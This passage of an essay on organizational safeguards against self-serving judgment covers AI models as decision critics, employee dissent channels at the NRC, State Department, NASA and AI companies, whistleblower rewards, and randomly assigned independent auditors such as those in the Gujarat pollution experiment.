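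The most encouraging result comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In 92 of the groups, an assistant based on GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, but it didn't know which candidate was best. With the assistant, 52 groups (57%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of the 46 groups (33%) without it.

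The experiment tested all three kinds of help together, so it can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, and that contribution may have been small. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the assistant were much more likely to vote unanimously. Those groups also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the assistant helping people agree, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement.

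*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that research on AI devil's advocates has focused on tasks with verifiable answers. Whether a company should accept a risk has no verifiable answer, so an AI critic may have as little effect there as the consider-the-opposite prompt, which hardly changed law students' views of fairness.

### Can a lab's own model criticize the lab?

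No model in these experiments was asked to judge the company that built it. An AI company that used its own model as a decision red team would control everything in the earlier table. It would train the critic, choose the documents, write the instructions and receive the answer, and it wouldn't have to reply to the model.

The easiest mistake, even in good faith, is to reword the request until the model's criticism softens. An employee asks the model to criticize a release plan, thinks the answer is unfair, and rewords the request. By the fifth attempt the criticism is milder, and she sincerely believes she has written a better prompt. A human critic would notice being asked the same question five times. The company can limit this by having an outsider set the wording in advance and by keeping every answer.

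Training could also bias the model toward its developer, for instance if it learned from the company's own account of its safety work. It could instead make the model harsher on its developer if the company tried hard to avoid favoritism. An outsider could measure the self-serving gap by making two copies of each of 50 safety reports, identical except that one names the model's developer and the other names a rival. She would then ask the model, in separate sessions, for the probability of a serious accident. If its answers averaged 12% for its developer and 17% for the rival, the gap would be five percentage points in its developer's favor.

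A gap of zero would be reassuring but would not show that the model is a good critic. The model might recognize its developer's work from the details, whatever name is on the report. It might also be equally lenient with every company. And it may miss certain flaws in the system under review, particularly if that system is a newer version of itself with similar training.

A model from another developer avoids some of these problems. If the company doesn't want to send its secrets to a competitor, it can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It should not treat three models as independent critics, however, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

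A lab's own model is more promising as a research assistant to human critics than as a critic itself. It can read thousands of pages of test results and list every result that conflicts with the launch memo. Many items on the list will be trivial or wrong. But if an engineer checks one, finds it worrying, and raises it at the release meeting under her own name, her colleagues have an authentic dissenter to answer, one who believes the objection and, unlike the model, takes a risk by raising it.

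## Protecting and rewarding dissent

An engineer who objects under her own name takes a risk, and colleagues who share her doubts may keep quiet. Some fear for their careers, some think speaking up won't change the decision, and some stay silent out of loyalty to a team or mission they believe in. A measure that addresses one of these reasons may have no effect on another, or may make it worse.

| Measure | Fear for one's career | Sense of futility | Loyalty |
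|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Helps, unless only a few people could know the facts | Can make it worse, since managers can't ask the author questions | Little effect |
| Ban on retaliation | Helps if someone outside the chain of command enforces it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Duty to answer in writing | Little effect | Helps if the person answering can change the decision | Some help, since objecting becomes routine |
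| Payment | Makes up for lost income | Little effect | Can make it worse, since objecting for money looks disloyal |
| Promotion or awards | Helps if staff see it happen | Some help | Helps, by treating dissent as good work |

Most of these entries rest on reasoning rather than experiments, but there is evidence that fear and a sense of futility both discourage dissent. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the dissent procedures at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some employees didn't voice disagreement because they feared the consequences, and others because they didn't trust the process to reach the right decision.

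### The nuclear regulator's record

The NRC has published an unusual amount about its procedures. An employee who disagrees with a draft she worked on can file a "non-concurrence", which the manager signing the document has to consider. If she disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted, she can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal the decision.

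NRC staff rarely use either procedure. They do so about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) comes closest to a count of changed decisions. An internal panel read all 47 cases filed since 1994 and recommended special awards for two employees whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. That is 4% of the cases, but the true number could be several times higher, because the panel was looking for people the agency had failed to reward, and six other filers had already received recognition. NRC (2014) reported 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but did not report how many of those decisions favored the employee.

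Even a full count would leave out employees who persuaded their managers in conversation, which is how the NRC says it settles the vast majority of disagreements. Harrison also warns against judging the program by the number of filings. Fewer filings could mean managers have started to listen earlier, or that staff have given up.

People who filed have given very different accounts of the process. For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), auditors interviewed 27 employees who had experience with the program. Only nine felt that the agency had directly addressed their issue, although 18 would use the process again. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, according to the man who filed it, a panel member had to check his own calculations. The experiments with mock prosecutors suggest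 that preparing a case biases the person who prepares it. If so, that panel member would have been a poor choice of reviewer.

By 2014 filers sounded much happier. Of the nine who answered a survey, eight said the agency had treated them fairly and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, so the results exclude anyone who had left in frustration.

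The evidence on retaliation is just as thin. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions. These percentages are consistent with as few as eight respondents, in which case they would represent six, five and two people.

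For its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the NRC's Office of the Inspector General checked the performance appraisals of employees who had filed non-concurrences. Three had received lower ratings in the period after they filed, but nothing in the appraisals linked the drop to the filing. A manager who marks someone down for dissenting is unlikely to write that in the appraisal. But some employees' ratings fall in any given year, and the auditors reported no comparison with colleagues who hadn't filed.

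Fear of retaliation is easier to measure than retaliation itself, and it keeps people quiet whether or not it is justified. Although the NRC gives some dissenters awards, its 2014 figures show that 18% of staff worried that using the differing professional opinion process could harm their careers, and another 46% were unsure. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), a critical account of the agency, cites a 2015 survey in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

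Harrison found that filers mostly worried about whether the process reached the right answer, and the managers who decided cases about how much time it took. The process the NRC introduced in March 2026 is closer to what the managers wanted. It cuts the target time for a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and gives less effort to issues that a screening tool ranks as less important for safety. Filers had also complained about delays, so they may benefit too. But a manager who wrongly dismissed a risk could easily rank it as minor when a filer raises it again. Someone with no part in the original decision should recheck a sample of the low-ranked cases.

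### Diplomats and astronauts

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in the early 1970s, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to send objections about foreign policy to the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff, which is responsible for acting on them. The department's rules forbid reprisals and forbid telling anyone unauthorized who wrote a message.

The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports an average of almost nine dissent messages a year, with a record of 33 in 1977. It maintains that the messages have an impact, and describes adapted policies, shifted timelines and meetings with senior officials, but doesn't say how many decisions were reversed. Outsiders can't easily count reversals, because the messages are sensitive, often classified, and kept confidential to protect the people who write them. Even the number of messages the State Department has received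 is difficult to track, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

The Foreign Service Journal recounts that when the department was designing the channel, the chair of the department's Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected that nothing required the department to act on a dissent. The objection is fair, but requiring the department to do what every dissenter recommends would give each employee a veto. An organization can probably promise no more than a written answer, with reasons, from someone who could change the policy.

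Protection also depends on who is in charge. In January 2017, about a thousand State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and the president's spokesman said they should "get with the program" or go. In Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023), a department official with a 38-year career recalls "some hostility" under Trump and says leaks to the press made relations worse. Leaks are a problem for dissent channels because leaders who expect a message to reach the press have a reason to discourage people from writing it.

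NASA changed its rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, engineers worried that debris had damaged the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests for images of it. NASA now separates technical authority from program management, so an engineer can take a safety objection to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent, which can go up to NASA's administrator. Having to choose makes it harder to stay silent out of loyalty.

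According to Harrison's comparison of agencies, NASA also accepts anonymous dissents and has an ombudsman, but it measures how well the system works only through questions in staff surveys. The main evidence therefore comes from later missions. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Aerospace America reported that a NASA-appointed team found the agency's desire to have two companies able to transport crews had at times overridden technical concerns. An organizational interest had again weakened a safety judgment, two decades after NASA rewrote its rules to prevent this.

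Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the same problems in the Starliner failure that he and two colleagues found when they studied the Columbia accident, where the culture made it hard for technical experts to dissent. NASA's outside safety panel, in its report for 2025, also listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Nobody has counted how many launches dissent has improved. After Starliner's thrusters failed, though, NASA took the cautious option and brought the capsule home without the astronauts.

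### Paying people to speak up

Under the US False Claims Act, a private citizen can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and these rewards are often available, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, but health care fraud may also be easier for them to see, since billing clerks handle the false invoices.

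*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) offers a better test. It uses more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits and three appeals court rulings that raised potential rewards in some parts of the country but not others. Where rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits.

One objection to paying whistleblowers is that it attracts false reports. If that were the main effect, the government should have dismissed many of the extra suits quickly. Instead, its investigations took 36.5% longer on average, and slightly more of the suits ended in settlements. This is good evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because the rulings raised rewards partly by raising the damages and penalties that companies faced, which gave them a stronger reason to settle even weak cases.

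Critics also worry that rewards could weaken trust. An employee hoping for a reward might go straight to the authorities before the company has a chance to fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally first. But they could only study disputes that reached a court, so they can't say whether employees became more guarded with each other.

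The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs a similar program under a 2010 law, paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed under state laws, and estimated that the program made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely. The program also attracts many unhelpful tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the nearly 25,000 tips the SEC received in its 2024 financial year.

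Whistleblower suits may save more money by deterring fraud than they recover in settlements. A study by Leder-Luis found that suits over Medicare fraud saved the government about ten times the value of the settlements, according to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a summary from a law firm with an interest in the result.

Whistleblowers often face retaliation. Of the 17 employees in the 2010 study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. In the larger sample that Dey and colleagues studied, companies fired more than a third of the whistleblowers, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These accounts come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, so they exclude anyone who had no reason to sue because the company fixed the problem.

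Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers ended up with incomes up to $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income. However, the income estimates are rough because they are based on the typical income in each person's neighborhood. The reward is also an average, and a whistleblower whose suit fails gets nothing.

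More basically, these programs are hard to apply to interest-driven belief because they pay for evidence that someone broke the law, and a manager who sincerely underestimates a risk usually hasn't. A tester who thinks a 2% chance of disaster is too high has no fraud to report and no fine to share.

A company could instead pay for accuracy by recording her forecasts next to the product team's and rewarding whoever is closer over many forecasts. This avoids paying people just for objecting, which would produce more of the role-players who, Nemeth found, are easy to dismiss. It would still not help with the rarest disasters, because nobody can score forecasts of them in time.

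### What AI companies have changed

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged dissent by asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released most former employees from the promise.

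A threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out. It also meant that outsiders who noticed how few former employees criticized OpenAI couldn't tell whether the rest were satisfied or had signed.

The written rules have improved since then. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. That month, it promised not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns, and committed to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

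California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some protections mandatory. A frontier AI developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports, to the authorities or a manager, a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly.

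The law mostly addresses employees' fear of speaking up. The updates and the quarterly reports may help with the sense that speaking up is futile, but telling an employee that an investigation is continuing doesn't answer her objection. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower laws. The law also doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any fine.

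It is not known whether these channels have changed any release decision. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

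The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It was not a survey, so "many" could mean a large or small share of the staff. The debates show that people at both companies voice doubts internally. But some also took their doubts to a reporter, which suggests they either didn't trust the internal channels or had tried them without success.

Both companies replied with examples of caution. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Objections from staff may have contributed to either change, but neither company credited them in its reply.

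Employees who publicly voice alarm aren't necessarily dissenting, and they don't need protection to agree with their boss. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, but the words came from an essay by the company's chief executive.

To show that its channel works, a company would have to publish how many objections it received, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who objected still worked there two years later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a full record like this. Under SB 53, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year, starting in 2027, about the reports employees make to that office. This will give some indication of how employees use that office's channel, but it won't cover objections that stay inside a company. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors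 with access close to an employee's, could collect information about those objections if their agreements allowed it.

### Shares in the outcome

A ban on retaliation doesn't remove an employee's financial stake in shares she already owns. In a hypothetical case, an engineer holds $3 million in company stock and expects a delayed release to cut its value by 5%. If she persuades the company to delay, she expects to lose $150,000 even if no one retaliates against her. That is slightly more than the expected reward under the False Claims Act.

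But one engineer rarely decides a release. If her objection has a 1% chance of causing the delay, speaking up costs her only $1,500 on average, which is unlikely to silence someone who fears a catastrophe. Equity probably does more damage by giving her colleagues a reason to resent her, because a delay would cost them money too, and by giving her a reason to believe that the model is safe. Mayraz's subjects shifted their price forecasts for far smaller stakes.

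Money may not be the main motive. In a reply to the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a commenter who says they work at OpenAI guesses that quite a few employees, especially senior ones, are no longer driven by financial gain and care more about achieving something important. If so, equity would have less effect on their judgment, but some bias would remain, because someone who hopes to make history with a model also has a stake in releasing it.

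A company can reduce the financial pressure on its release reviewers to approve a model by paying them in cash, or by letting them sell their shares before they judge it. It should also make sure that nobody can cancel equity an employee has already earned. The executives who receive the reviewers' advice would still have their own interest in releasing the model.

### When nobody disagrees

Every measure so far depends on someone inside the company disagreeing. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could end up without such people. In its example, a plan has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the plan look acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely but mistakenly support it. This could happen unintentionally if interviewers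 prefer candidates who seem enthusiastic about the work.

The essay presents this as a possible mechanism and doesn't measure how often it happens, but the OpenAI commenter calls selective hiring "very real". The commenter says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. The commenter knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on such worries, and considers that case complicated. If this is typical, laws against retaliation address the least common way that companies lose dissenters.

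The people who stay may also have a respectable reason to keep quiet. Another commenter points out that employees at several AI companies each believe their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. Some may be right, but they can't all work for the most responsible company. An employee who trusts their own company more than its competitors has a reason to tolerate a risky release, since a delay might help a worse competitor.

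The doubts reported by Axios suggest that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has filtered out everyone who disagrees. But at any company, a dissent channel may receive no objections to a release because the evidence is reassuring, because staff are afraid to object, or because the people who would have objected work elsewhere.

A company could investigate the last possibility by having an outsider question people who resigned or turned down a job offer. Suppose these people put the chance of a serious accident at 20% on average, while current staff put it at 5% (these figures are also invented). The difference would show that the agreement inside the company depends partly on who works there, and the company would need to get its second opinion from someone it doesn't employ. It wouldn't show who was right, because people who leave may have exaggerated fears and current staff may know about newer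 safeguards.

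## Independent reviewers and the effect of who appoints and pays them

An organization that gets an outside review usually chooses and pays the reviewer. The reviewer may deliberately slant the report to keep the client. But she can also come to share the client's view sincerely, without a bribe or a threat, and then neither of them will notice anything wrong.

A client can get a favorable report from an honest reviewer by choosing which reviewer to hire. Suppose five qualified reviewers would put the chance of a serious accident at 3%, 6%, 10%, 12% and 19% (invented figures). If the client talks to all five and hires the most reassuring one, the report's estimate will be seven percentage points below the group's average.

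Reviewers also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists who practiced in jurisdictions with the death penalty. Eighteen, less than a tenth of the sample, would evaluate defendants in capital cases for the defense but not for the prosecution, and none would work only for the prosecution. On average, those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party.

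Being hired by one side adds a bias of its own. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders for risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defense experts did. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, when the researchers later showed the experts how their scores compared, the experts still thought other people were the ones at risk of bias.

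More careful reasoning may not stop experts from favoring the side they work for. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of abuse. Half of them used a grid to compare each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. Those working for the defense still picked out more evidence against the child's account than those working for the child's side, and the grid made no detectable difference. The bias was slight and only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly.

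Repeat business gives a reviewer a lasting stake in the client's approval. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies' credit, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

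Familiarity can bias auditors even when no fee is at stake, because they can give a neighbor the benefit of the doubt without thinking of it as a favor. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their own town's budget. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that 57% of these auditors got a second term, 31% lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician.

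### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

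Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that auditors were skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the other 240 under the old rules. At the treated plants they made four changes:

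- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges back-check 20% of the readings. A back-check is an unannounced repeat measurement by a second party, used to test a reviewer's accuracy. Half of these took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
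- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each auditor's accuracy score was the average signed difference between their readings and the back-checks, so auditors lost money mainly when their readings were too high or too low on average.

Checking 20% of audit reports is likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many of them. A single false report has an 80% chance of not being checked, but if she falsifies ten, and the checks are independent, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

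Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. Duflo and colleagues rechecked some of these plants without telling the auditors that they might. They found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

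The new system cut these false reports by 80%, but auditors at treated plants still reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, and not just which auditors took part. Duflo and colleagues could test whether more honest auditors had volunteered for the new system because some firms worked under both systems at once (nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms. When the within-firm comparison also subtracts the back-check readings, which are available for far fewer plants, the effect is about as large but less precise, and no longer statistically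 significant.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every treated plant got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with back-checks. Two comparisons, neither randomized, hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and auditors at untreated plants reported more accurately if someone had recently back-checked them.

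### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the treated plants were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the untreated ones. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the untreated group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of breaking the rules.

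Better reviews led only the dirtiest plants to cut pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator was likely to punish them severely. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

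The Gujarat results may apply only partly to interest-driven belief, because most of the false reports were probably not sincere. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows she is making it up. Penalties may have much less effect on a reviewer who sincerely believes the client is right. Random assignment and a fixed fee should work better on such a reviewer, because they remove the client's power to select a sympathetic reviewer and the reviewer's reason to hope the client is right. Back-checks work only where a second person can repeat the measurement. For example, a second engineer can rerun a test of a model's safeguards, but can't measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

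In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

### Changing only the appointment

Italy's reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. In 2011 the national government replaced mayors' choice of auditor with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors had no control over that date. Vannutelli could therefore compare towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

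After the switch, towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The towns collected over 20% more property tax and did not cut spending. They apparently did this by pursuing owners who had previously escaped the tax, since the effect was stronger in places with more undeclared housing.

The reform also brought in many new auditors, and finances might have improved because they were better or more motivated. In small towns, the improvement came largely from places assigned a newcomer. But finances also improved in towns with more than 5,000 people, which could be assigned only experienced auditors. The effects were concentrated in towns whose newly assigned auditor lived at least an hour away, which fits the idea that familiarity had made auditors lenient.

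These results concern town finances, not the accuracy of the audits. The national government wanted larger surpluses, but some residents may have preferred lower taxes. Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, so choosing reviewers at random could do harm if it replaced a biased expert with an impartial reviewer who didn't understand the work. The reform was also partly undone in December 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

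### Official budget forecasts

Governments have an interest in good news when they forecast their own economic growth and budgets. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Budget forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. American and British forecasts three years ahead were off by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the deficits themselves, so both governments were in effect repeatedly predicting that their deficits would disappear.

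Some of this may be deliberate, since a finance ministry can publish an ambitious target knowing that spending will creep up. But growth forecasts were also too optimistic, by 1.8 percentage points at the three-year horizon, and a ministry has much less control over growth than over spending.

The bias was worse in booms, and worst in booms in eurozone countries, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel concludes that governments met the limit by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. A product team faces the same temptation when forecasting a high risk would delay its launch.

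Under a rule Chile introduced in 2000, politicians choose the budget target, but two panels of outside experts estimate how far the economy is from its long-run trend and the medium-term price of copper, the country's main export. The government can't justify a deficit by predicting a recovery that the panels don't expect. Chile saved most of its windfall when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, and could then spend freely in the 2009 recession.

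Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts were, on average, if anything too pessimistic. But the averages cover 1977 to 2009, and 23 of those 33 years came before the rule. A country with cautious forecasters may also be more willing to set up cautious institutions. Chile shows that such panels can work in practice, but we can't tell from one country with a copper boom how much they contributed.

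Many more countries have since set up fiscal councils, public bodies that independently assess a government's budget plans and forecasts. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, count 54 in operation at the end of 2024. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, described the evidence that these councils helped as still tentative.

The evidence for fiscal councils is now stronger. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) compares 55 European and Latin American countries that introduced councils at different times, or not at all, between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's introduction, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five years. The delay suggests that governments changed their habits as they learned that someone would keep checking.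 A company that drops outside review after a year without improvement may be stopping too soon. However, governments chose when to create their councils, and some may have reformed their budgeting in other ways at the same time.

Independent forecasters can also adopt the bias they are supposed to correct. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD had some of the same problems as those of the governments they covered. They suggest that the two organizations lacked information of their own, so when a government's forecast was higher than theirs, they couldn't tell whether it reflected private knowledge or wishful thinking, and they moved toward it.

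### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing who pays a reviewer is much cheaper than replacing her. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. The experimenters paid some advisers when the participant's guess was accurate and others when it was high. They disclosed the incentive to only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high guesses.

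Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough, so their guesses were less accurate than without one. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the guesser.

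Later experiments suggest that disclosure does not always do harm. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found the result stated in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict, and many did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

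Disclosure therefore seems most useful before the appointment, when the reviewer can still give up the interest or the organization can still choose someone else. A note at the end of the report that the client paid for it comes too late for either. It also leaves readers to guess how much to correct for the conflict, and the guessers got that correction wrong even in the simple coin-jar task.

### Committees that only advise

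Many reviewers can't block a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about some new drugs, but makes the decision itself. Daval and colleagues (2023), writing in JAMA Health Forum, found that its decisions matched 88% of the committees' votes between 2010 and 2021. It approved 97% of the drugs the committees favored and turned down 67% of those they voted against.

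Frequent agreement doesn't show that the committees are powerful, because the two sides could agree this often even if the FDA ignored every vote. Its staff and the committee read the same trial results, and both will favor a drug that clearly works. The FDA also writes the briefing papers and the questions, so it may be influencing the committees. On the other hand, it tends to send them its harder cases, which should lower the rate of agreement.

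Suppose agency A agrees with its committee 90% of the time but would have made all of those decisions anyway. Agency B agrees only 70% of the time, but in a fifth of all cases the committee's vote changed its decision. B's committee has far more influence. To measure influence, an agency would have to record its intended decision before the committee meets and compare it with the final one. A company could do the same with its outside reviewers at almost no cost.

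A committee can also have influence that an agreement rate doesn't measure. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with one favorable trial and one unfavorable one. None of its 11 members accepted the favorable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. Medicare, which insures older Americans, later restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew it. The committee's vote was public, so unlike a confidential memo to the FDA, it could have contributed to both decisions, though it isn't clear how much it did.

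### A checklist for appointing a reviewer

Random assignment requires enough qualified reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while only a few organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, evaluate the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers for longer than a year where they are scarce or need months to learn the client's systems. A long term keeps most of the benefit of random assignment if the client can neither end nor renew it, although the reviewer and client will grow more familiar with each other.

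Nobody has tested the right to publish as rigorously as the package of measures was tested in Gujarat. The argument for it is that a company that can veto publication can commission five reviews and release only the most favorable one, which brings back selection after the reviews are finished.

The European Union's revised budget rules offer a model for the duty to respond. Under their "comply or explain" principle, a government that rejects a fiscal council's assessment has to give its reasons. Grevesmühl (2025), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, found that member states' progress in adopting the revised rules was uneven as of May 2024, so it is too early to say whether the requirement to explain has any effect.

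| Feature | What to arrange | How an organization can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An outsider draws the reviewer from a qualified list, for one fixed term | It writes the list, or offers the reviewer a job afterwards |
| Payment | A shared fund pays a fee set in advance, high enough to cover the work | It buys other services from the same reviewer |
| Access | The reviewer sees original data and can question staff alone | It supplies a summary, and the reviewer adopts its estimates |
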